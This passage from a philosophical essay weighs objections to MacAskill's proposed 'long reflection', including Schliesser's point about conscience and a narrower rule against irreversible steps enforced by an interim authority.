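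MacAskill could answer that proposing an idea is not legislating, and that people who oppose a long reflection also want to decide something for everyone. If nobody coordinates a delay, the fastest group will choose, and it won't have asked for consent either. This is a good answer to the charge that advocates have no right even to argue for a long reflection, but it doesn't answer Schliesser's point about conscience. A procedure that made everyone treat their deepest beliefs as open questions would favour people who already think that way.

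A narrower version would forbid irreversible steps without requiring anyone to reflect. A religious community could keep teaching that it already knows the truth, as long as it didn't impose its law on everyone or fill the galaxies with believers. Many people with firm convictions could accept this, but not those who believe they have a duty to act now. The interim authority would have to stop them by force.
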